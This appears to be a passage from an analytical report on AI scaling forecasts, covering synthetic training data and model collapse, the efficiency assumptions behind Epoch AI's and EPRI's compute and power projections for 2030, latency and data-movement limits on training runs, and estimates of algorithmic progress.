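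The estimate also assumes that developers keep everything the model generates. If they reject nine tokens out of ten, generation takes over ten times as much compute as training, and the total rises more than elevenfold, equivalent to about a year and a half of growth in compute. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

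### Model collapse

A model that learns from another model's output may also copy its mistakes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when this continues for several generations. They further trained OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another dataset, and repeated the process.

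Training on the original articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of those articles, performance worsened, according to the paper, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Later models also produced more and more text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, and some that it would never have produced. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original articles in its training data, performance declined only slightly.

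Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse and attribute it mainly to sampling. A phrase that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million tokens. If it is absent, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any model trained on that model's output. Rare facts and expressions therefore disappear first. Their use of beam search to generate text probably made this worse, because beam search looks for the most likely continuation and so avoids unusual ones.

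In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), each model also generated text for the next one, but the new text was added to the real data and all the earlier synthetic data instead of replacing them. Collapse did not occur under those conditions. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, human writing makes up only a tenth of the total after nine rounds, but all of it remains in the data. The models generated text by random sampling, which preserves more variety than beam search.

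Developers have no reason to throw away the human text they have, so the milder result fits their situation better. Machine-written pages will still make new crawls of the web less useful, but new pages have little effect on the forecasts, which assume the stock grows by at most 10% a year.

### What rewriting adds

Most synthetic text for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, comes from small models that rewrite web pages as clearer articles, summaries or sets of questions and answers. Rewriting takes much less compute than the method in Epoch AI's estimate. A rewriting model with 8 billion parameters uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token it writes, including those for reading a source of similar length. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on that token takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so rewriting adds about 5% to the training compute.

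The gain from synthetic text depends heavily on its kind. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten web pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, but with large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Textbooks that a model wrote from keywords did worse on their own and helped much less in mixtures, which Kang and colleagues consider consistent with model collapse. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, and rewriting cleans up bad pages, so a forecaster who also counts the gain from filtering may count part of this speed-up twice.

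Two experiments measured how much human-written text could be replaced by machine rewrites. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and a model with 300 million parameters. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document up to 32 times. They also tried joining all the versions of a document into one very long document, and inserting explanations between the parts of the original. Inserting explanations worked best.

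In most of their tests for *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave each main model a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of text. They trained a rewriting model by rewarding text that was well written, faithful to its source and useful for training the main model. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriting model to target what the main model hadn't yet learned.

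| Experiment | Human text (billion tokens) | Gain over repeated passes | Delay at 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, rewriting | 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.4 years |
| Kim and colleagues, added explanations | 0.2 | 1.80 | 0.7 years |
| Yu and Xiong, 400 million parameters | 0.4 to 1.2 | 3.4 to 8.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 years |
| Yu and Xiong, 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 years |
| Yu and Xiong, 2 billion parameters | 4 | 3.4 | 1.4 years |

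The gains differ partly because the groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary web text, and compared rewriting with repeated training that already used strong regularisation. Yu and Xiong measured accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests. Their model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly better on average than one trained on 57 billion tokens of distinct human text. It scored higher on a test of common-sense questions (46% to 41%) but lower on HellaSwag (49% to 53%), in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Part of the gain may therefore come from practice with questions and answers, so the smaller gains are safer to use in a forecast of general language ability.

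A commercial experiment shows the same problem. DatologyAI, which prepares training data, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that a model trained on two passes over 10 billion tokens averaged 45.5% on 14 tests, while one trained on 20 billion distinct tokens averaged 46.2%. Having a model continue the original passages also gave 46.2%. The company's own rewriting method gave 50.4%, well above the result with twice as much real text, so making up for missing text can't explain the whole gain.

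Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues got the lowest loss with about 30% rewritten pages, while *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports the best scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text. The two groups agree that the rewriting model needn't be large. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters was no better at rewriting than one with 8 billion.

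Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, mostly by rewriting web pages. This shows that developers can produce trillions of synthetic tokens, but without a similar model trained only on human text, it doesn't show how many human tokens they replaced.

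All these multipliers leave out the human text used to train the rewriting model. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times as much as the 200 million in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and some of what the models learned may pass into the rewritten pages. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the only source of the gains, and that with enough compute, rewriting could help even if the rewriting model had been trained only on the same text as the new model. A developer who has already trained on all the usable text would need rewriting to work under that condition, because no model would have been trained on more text.

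*It's All Training* (2026) tests an extreme form of rewriting, a wholly synthetic dataset based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Its models got the best scores for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than competing models. But when asked about subjects outside those articles, one of them declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on the web. This shows that the rewriting added little to the range of subjects the model could answer questions about, although declining is better than making something up.

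### Turning compute into data

By 2025, Epoch AI had a stronger reason to think that a shortage of human text wouldn't stop growth. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. The model writes the attempts itself, so one human-written problem can yield a lot of training data. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 using tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens.

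That is a ratio of roughly 100,000 to one, but multiplying the stock of text by it would be wrong, because the trillions of tokens are attempts at the same limited set of problems. They can teach a model to use what it knows more reliably, but they contain few new facts. A model can also generate only what it already has some chance of writing, and *AI in 2030* mentions early evidence that this limits reasoning training compared with learning from a larger model. Tools and simulated environments can loosen this limit by giving the model information it didn't have.

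The method works best where a computer can check the answer. Tests can check a program, a known result can check a calculation, and the rules of a game determine who won. Even these checks are incomplete, since a program can pass its tests but fail on other inputs, and a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

Much other work can't be checked this way, because no test can establish that a story is engaging, a research idea is worth pursuing or advice suits the person who asked for it. Developers can have another model judge the answers, and Epoch AI argues that judging a story or a research paper is also easier than writing one. But the judge's errors limit how good the selected answers can get, however many the model generates. A judge can partly check rewritten text by comparing it with its source. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, training the rewriter raised the share of faithful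 question-and-answer texts from 35% to 96%. But this comparison can't detect errors in the source, and generating more text can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

Reasoning training also reduces the demand for text, because it uses compute that would otherwise go to pretraining. By the square rule, a developer who moves half of a run's compute to reasoning needs 1.4 times less text, which postpones exhaustion by about five months. Moving nine tenths postpones it by 1.3 years. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, then a year after text runs out, compute-optimal pretraining can use only a fifth of the compute in the largest possible run, and a year later only 4%. Growth in training compute would then depend on whether reasoning and other synthetic data were useful enough to justify using the rest.

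## How much of the computing power projected for 2030 rests on efficiency gains?

Developers need chips, electricity and money to train models, and forecasters expect them to get more computation from each by 2030. In Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast, efficiency gains and longer training runs reduce the power needed for the largest run from about 135 gigawatts to 6.

### An earlier ceiling

In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) expected a much earlier limit. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser asked how long anyone could afford to sustain that growth.

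The projection used the prices Google charged for its own AI chips, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At those prices, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million, and the trend in training compute implied a model costing over $450 million by the end of 2021. If prices stayed constant, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. That date would move to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

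Even the fastest fall in prices delayed the limit by only 11 months because demand for compute was growing so fast. If demand had grown only fourfold a year from the same starting point, the cost would have passed GDP around the end of 2029 at constant prices, in early 2031 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in late 2032 if it doubled every two years. The fastest fall in prices would then have delayed the limit by almost three years.

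Lohn and Musser had little hope of rapid gains from hardware. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Most of the improvement had come from less precise arithmetic, which they thought was close to its practical limit. Better algorithms couldn't make up the difference, since the 25-fold efficiency gain in image classifiers between 2012 and 2018 was far smaller than the 300,000-fold growth in compute.

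They also calculated when the world would run out of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips a year reached data centres, 28 million of them from Nvidia. By December 2025, the trend would require all of these chips to work on one model for three years. Their supply estimate was far too high, since Epoch AI cites shipments of only 2.64 million Nvidia data-centre chips in 2022. But at 11.5-fold annual growth, correcting even a tenfold overestimate brings the date forward by only 11 months.

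Lohn and Musser correctly expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend for its release date, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described slower growth in the early 2020s. But compute still grew four- to fivefold a year, and at that slower rate, assumptions about efficiency matter much more.

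### From 135 gigawatts to 6

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year for six years, the largest run in 2030 will use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama. With the same chips and methods, that run would draw 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average electricity generation in the United States.

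Epoch AI divided the 5,000-fold increase by 24, the product of three factors:

- Chips will perform 4 times as many operations per watt, because efficiency has improved 1.28-fold a year since 2010.
- Developers will switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and let an H100 perform twice as many operations per second.
- Training runs will last 3 times as long, because their length has grown 20% a year. Llama's 72 days would become about 216.

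The result is 5.6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounds to 6. The table leaves out each factor in turn. The third column shows the largest training run that 5.6 gigawatts could then support, and the last column shows how long developers would take to make up the difference if compute grew fourfold a year.

| Gains assumed | Power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (gigawatts) | Largest run on 5.6 gigawatts (FLOP) | Equivalent delay |
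|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.6 | 2 × 10²⁹ | none |
| No 8-bit arithmetic | 11 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 0.5 years |
| No longer runs | 17 | 7 × 10²⁸ | 0.8 years |
| No better chips | 23 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 years |
| None | 135 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 years |

Longer runs spread the same computation over more days, so the developer needs fewer chips and less power at any one time but uses the same total energy. At full power, Llama's cluster would use about 47 gigawatt-hours in 72 days, and the 2030 run would use about 29,000 gigawatt-hours in 216 days. That is about 625 times as much energy but only about 208 times as much power. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres were paying, electricity for the 2030 run would cost about $2.5 billion, however long the run took.

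The switch to 8-bit numbers can happen only once, whereas chips can keep improving for longer. Researchers have also experimented with 4-bit training, but Epoch AI left it out because it was unclear whether it would work in practice.

### How much power one developer could get

A developer would also have to obtain the 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that data centres in the United States had a capacity of 40 gigawatts in 2024, and that 15% annual growth would raise this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. It expected uses other than AI to take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most chips might control a third of that 30 and devote 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, to one training run.

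This estimate is fragile because the 30 gigawatts for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, total capacity and the power taken by other uses. If total capacity grew 10% a year and other uses grew as expected, AI would get 12 gigawatts and the largest training run about 3. At 20% growth, AI would get 61 gigawatts and the largest run about 16. Epoch AI considered growth from 10% to 30% achievable, so the uncertainty about supply is at least as large as the fourfold gain from better chips.

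"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimates that a training run spread over several sites could use 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The high estimate is about 22 times the low one for power, but 100 times for compute. Most of that difference presumably comes from uncertainty about chip efficiency and the length of the run. A single campus might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts, enough for 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

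A year later, Epoch AI revised the calculation in a white paper for EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses the formula

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

The projection assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, run length by 10% to 20% a year, and hardware efficiency by 33% to 52% a year. The lower efficiency figure averages two estimates, 26% a year for a large set of chips and 40% for nine widely used ones. The higher figure adds a doubling of efficiency from 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years.

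The white paper's trend line reaches about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025. Without efficiency gains, 4.2-fold annual growth would raise this to 105 gigawatts by 2030. The less favourable efficiency assumptions reduce that to 16 gigawatts and the more favourable ones to 5, close to the published range of 4 to 16. The assumed gains therefore cut projected power by a factor of 7 to 20 over five years, compared with 24 over six years in the 2024 forecast.

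EPRI warns that 8-bit training may not deliver a full doubling, because less precise numbers can make training less effective or leave chips idle more often. It also notes that the terms in the formula affect each other. Developers with more efficient chips, for example, may train larger models instead of using less power. This makes electricity demand harder to predict, but it matters less for estimating a ceiling on the size of a training run. If power is the limit, chips that are four times as efficient allow a run four times as large.

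### More chips or faster chips?

Epoch AI estimated that chip factories could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These equivalents measure computing speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The 100 million therefore includes gains in chip performance, and the actual number of chips would be much smaller.

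The forecast combines growth in production with growth in speed. Epoch AI expected the speed of new chips to grow 44% a year and the production of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, to grow 30% to 100% a year. The main obstacles to increasing production were advanced packaging, which joins the dies to their memory, and the supply of that memory.

A simple calculation, shown in the table, can separate the two. It starts with production of 2 million H100s in 2024, adds up production through the end of 2030, and allocates 26% of the total to one training run. It converts chips to compute using the ratio in Epoch AI's median forecast. The calculation is cruder than the original simulation and gives a somewhat higher figure in the middle case.

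| Annual growth in dies | H100-equivalents if chips get 44% faster a year | Largest run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents if chips get no faster | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47 million | 4 × 10²⁹ | 9 million | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 60% | 137 million | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 22 million | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 100% | 454 million | 4 × 10³⁰ | 66 million | 6 × 10²⁹ |

Faster chips raise the ceiling on computing power in 2030 five- to sevenfold. The gain is smaller than the speedup of the newest chips, which would be about nine times as fast as an H100, because many of the chips in use would be older. If production growth could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, it matters even more, because that range changes the ceiling about tenfold when chips also get faster.

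In the middle row, chips that never improve would still allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI expected for 2030. But Epoch AI converts chips to compute using the H100's 8-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would support a run only half that size.

Some of the gain in speed may also be counted twice. Nvidia's B200 is 2.27 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, according to EPRI, but it contains two dies instead of one, so each die is only about 14% faster. A forecaster who multiplies growth in the number of dies by growth in speed per chip counts the second die twice. Epoch AI may have done this, judging by its description of its model, although it notes that the number of chips will grow more slowly than the number of dies if each chip contains several. If future gains in speed also come mostly from adding dies, the columns for chips that get no faster are more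 accurate.

The price of a training cluster also depends on efficiency. Epoch AI calculated that a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 30 million H100-equivalents. That many H100s would cost $900 billion at $30,000 each. Epoch AI put the cluster's cost at about $200 billion because it expected chips to get 44% faster each year but only 10% more expensive.

### A limit that more chips can't remove

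Some of the work in training has to happen in sequence. Each batch of text has to wait for the previous one, and within a batch, every layer of the model has to wait for the previous layer. However many chips a developer has, a run therefore takes at least

number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Larger batches mean fewer training steps, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the model learns little more from a larger batch than from a smaller one. Nobody knows how the critical batch size will change for much larger models.

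In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI first assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 was rumoured to have used. This gave a limit of 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. It then assumed that batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, which gave 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The similarity between the two ranges is surprising, because Epoch AI says elsewhere in the forecast that growing batches would raise the limit by an order of magnitude.

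Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarises a paper by two researchers, gives a formula that shows the effect more clearly:

N ≤ t × B / (80 × L × d)

N is the number of parameters, t the length of the run, B the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers and d the delay each time chips exchange results. The 80 is the product of 20 tokens per parameter and four exchanges per layer. With a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

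Compute grows with the square of N, so doubling the batch size or halving the delay quadruples the maximum compute. However, Epoch AI notes that delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance.

The 60-million-token batch in the 2024 forecast would alone raise this ceiling 225-fold. Yet a worked example in that forecast, with a nine-month run, gives only 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. It assumes that larger models need more layers, about 900 at that size, and that each layer adds a delay of 120 microseconds instead of 36. These assumptions cancel most of the benefit of larger batches and a longer run, which is partly why the two studies reach roughly the same ceiling despite their very different assumptions.

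Batch size matters even more when a developer spreads a run across distant data centres. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre around the United States. Synchronising the sites over this loop takes 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run can have at most 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest possible run is about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than the power supply would allow, but with batches of 4 million tokens it is about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, barely above the expected run.

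Both studies also assume 20 tokens per parameter and a single pass through the data. Training on more tokens per parameter takes more steps, which lowers the latency ceiling in proportion. At 100 tokens per parameter, the ceiling falls from 2 × 10³¹ to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Repeated passes also add steps, and Min found that repeated text works best with small batches. A forecaster therefore shouldn't combine the largest gains from repeated text with the highest latency ceiling.

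### When chips wait for data

As training runs grow, chips become less efficient long before delays make a run impossible. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the source of the formula above, calculates that in a three-month run, moving data would start to take longer than the arithmetic at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a tenth of the size of the run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

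Most of the computation in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers split among chips. With more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of each table. Halving the width and height of the pieces cuts a chip's arithmetic to an eighth, but the data it must read and write only to a quarter. As the pieces shrink, the chip eventually spends most of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips.

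The H100 performs more operations per second than the A100, but the largest training run it can do efficiently is smaller because its connections and memory didn't speed up as much. Counting only operations per second therefore overstates what new chips add to the largest runs.

The 2024 forecast doesn't include this loss. Epoch AI mentioned in a note that memory might be a tighter constraint than delays, but didn't model it. Its chip estimates assume that chips run at about 40% of their theoretical maximum. If that fell to 20% in a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the developer would need twice as many chips and about 11 gigawatts instead of 5.6. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the power estimate assumes a run of 216 days, and a longer run needs fewer chips.

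Larger batches would also help. Epoch AI tried a formula from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the best batch size grows nearly as fast as the square root of the number of training tokens. This moved the point where chip efficiency starts to decline from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, well beyond the 2030 run. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula gives batches of about 110 million tokens. If batches instead start at 4 million tokens for a model the size of GPT-3 and grow with the cube root of model size, they reach about 18 million tokens, a sixth of that. Whether chips would still be efficient in the 2030 run therefore depends on which rule for batch size is right.

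Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better connections between chips could raise the limits by at most two orders of magnitude. Raising them further would take larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers, and they expect both to be difficult.

### Faster progress makes runs shorter

Most efficiency gains raise the ceiling on compute, but rapid progress can also lower it by making long runs a poor investment. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date. An earlier start gives the model more time to train, but the developer has to use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T produces effective compute proportional to

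T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold and hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. These rates give r = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. The last column shows the compute 5.6 gigawatts would provide in a run of that length, with the chips and 8-bit arithmetic assumed in the 2024 forecast.

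| Fall in compute needed per year | Longest worthwhile run | Compute on 5.6 gigawatts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| 2-fold | 12.1 months | 3.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 6-fold | 5.7 months | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, training runs become shorter and the maximum compute for a run, measured in FLOP, falls by almost half. The models would be better anyway, because a single year of tenfold progress adds more than the shorter run takes away. Faster progress therefore lowers forecasts of training compute but raises forecasts of effective compute, which also counts efficiency gains.

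A developer also loses little by stopping well before the limit. By the same formula, a run half as long as the best one produces 82% as much effective compute, and a two-month run produces half as much as an 8.6-month run. Developers who fear that a competitor will release a better model first therefore have good reason to keep runs short.

Training runs had been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit on their length around May 2027. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer in 2027 and developers didn't compensate with more chips, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2.7 times less compute than the trend implies.

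### What changed in the 2025 forecast

In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI expects growth to come from more and better chips, and probably not from longer training runs. It cites reports that training runs for frontier models had settled at around two months. The 2024 power estimate assumed runs of about seven months.

The new projection is a run of 10²⁹ FLOP that draws about 10 gigawatts. In the 2024 forecast, a run twice as large needed only 6 gigawatts, so each gigawatt now provides about a third as much compute. This difference happens to match the threefold gain that Epoch AI had expected from longer runs, but Epoch AI derived the new figure by extending the historical growth in power, 2.1-fold a year, rather than by removing that gain.

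The report isn't consistent about the size of the run. Besides the figure of 10²⁹ FLOP, it says that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. EPRI puts xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030. Grok 3 used a cluster that drew about 150 megawatts. To train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP on 10 gigawatts, developers would need 3.7 times as much compute per gigawatt as Grok 3 had, slightly less than five years of 33% annual improvement in chips would provide. For 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, they would need 15 times as much, which would also require 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs.

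Past growth in power is also a poor guide to future growth if training runs stop getting longer. The energy used in frontier training grew about threefold a year, faster than power, because runs lengthened. Without longer runs, developers would need to run more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate. Given EPRI's figures for compute growth and hardware efficiency, power would then have to grow 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year, reaching 13 to 25 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year.

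Chip supply raises a similar problem. Epoch AI expects the world's total AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, about what 60% more dies and 44% faster chips each year would provide. A frontier training run used about 2.5% of that total in 2025. If run lengths stay the same and training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run will need about 40% of the total by 2030. At fivefold growth, it would need more than all of it. The 2024 forecast assumed that one run could use 26% of the total.

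Developers would then have to expand the supply of chips and power faster, but larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can buy up to $1 billion worth of chips in about half a year, while a data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

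## How fast does the computing needed for a given ability fall?

Developers who can't get enough chips or power may still be able to train better models if they find methods that need less computing. Researchers' estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, a much wider spread than in estimates of how fast hardware improves. Over five years, the lowest rate compounds to about 10-fold and the highest to several hundred million-fold.

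### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a test score and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these record lows gives the yearly rate. Hernandez and Brown used this method to find that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months, or falling 1.7-fold a year.

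The result depends heavily on the chosen score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the method to image classifiers at several levels of accuracy. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.67 months at 88%. That is a 2.9-fold fall per year at 60% and about a 250,000-fold fall per year at 88%. Few models reach a score close to the record, so the trend fitted for such a score is based on very little data.

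Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the same method on language models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and ability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach each of 12 levels on the index fell by 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The slowest rate came from two models released five weeks apart, and he gave it no weight. The median was 16-fold and his weighted average 57-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

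A commenter on the post argued that such a wide spread showed the method to be unreliable. The commenter also blamed the high average on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew the objection about the two models but not the one about the spread, and added that newer models might score well partly because their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks. Another problem is that a count of training compute leaves out the extra computing that reasoning models need each time someone uses them.

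The method can also give absurd results when two models come out close together. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Scher measured how quickly developers can reproduce, with less compute, an ability that some model already has. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can distil a better model, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The developer of the best model has no better model to distil, so forecasts of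 the frontier shouldn't use catch-up rates.

Catch-up rates are the relevant ones for rules that apply only to models above a certain training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years at the slowest rate, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the fastest.

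### A scaling law with a time term

The alternative is to use all the models for which data exist, and to fit a formula that includes the date. For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their results on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla study's loss formula and let parameters and data become more effective each year:

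loss = E + A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Combining the ten best of about 90 versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

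They calculated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, or about threefold a year. But no two models in their data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. They warned that some innovations might help only at large scale, in which case modern methods would not let a tiny model match a large one.

Later estimates of this kind have stayed near threefold a year, with wide intervals. Epoch AI lists the 2024 study at threefold, with an interval that widened to 1.5–64 after a data update. It also lists a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker at threefold, with an interval of 2–40.

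The formula assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this assumption could distort the result severalfold, because developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If a developer with excellent methods can beat its competitors with a modest dataset, it has little reason to collect a larger one. Results from such developers would make dataset size look less important than it is.

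Changes in loss over time determine only the product β × b, where b is the growth rate of effective data and β measures how quickly loss falls as datasets grow. The researcher therefore has to divide by β to get b. Experiments that hold methods constant put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study's fit gave about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, the study's estimate of b is about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to all algorithmic progress, the time for the computing needed for a given ability to halve would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, equivalent to a 1.12-fold efficiency gain a year.

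Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also go the other way, because the developers with the best methods may have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, the true growth rate was 45% a year, but the fitted rate was 93% when developers with better methods had smaller datasets and 16.5% when they had larger ones. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these biases seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

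Models differ a lot in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft, whose Phi models rely heavily on synthetic text, got about 60 times as much. Even after accounting for these factors, a single developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

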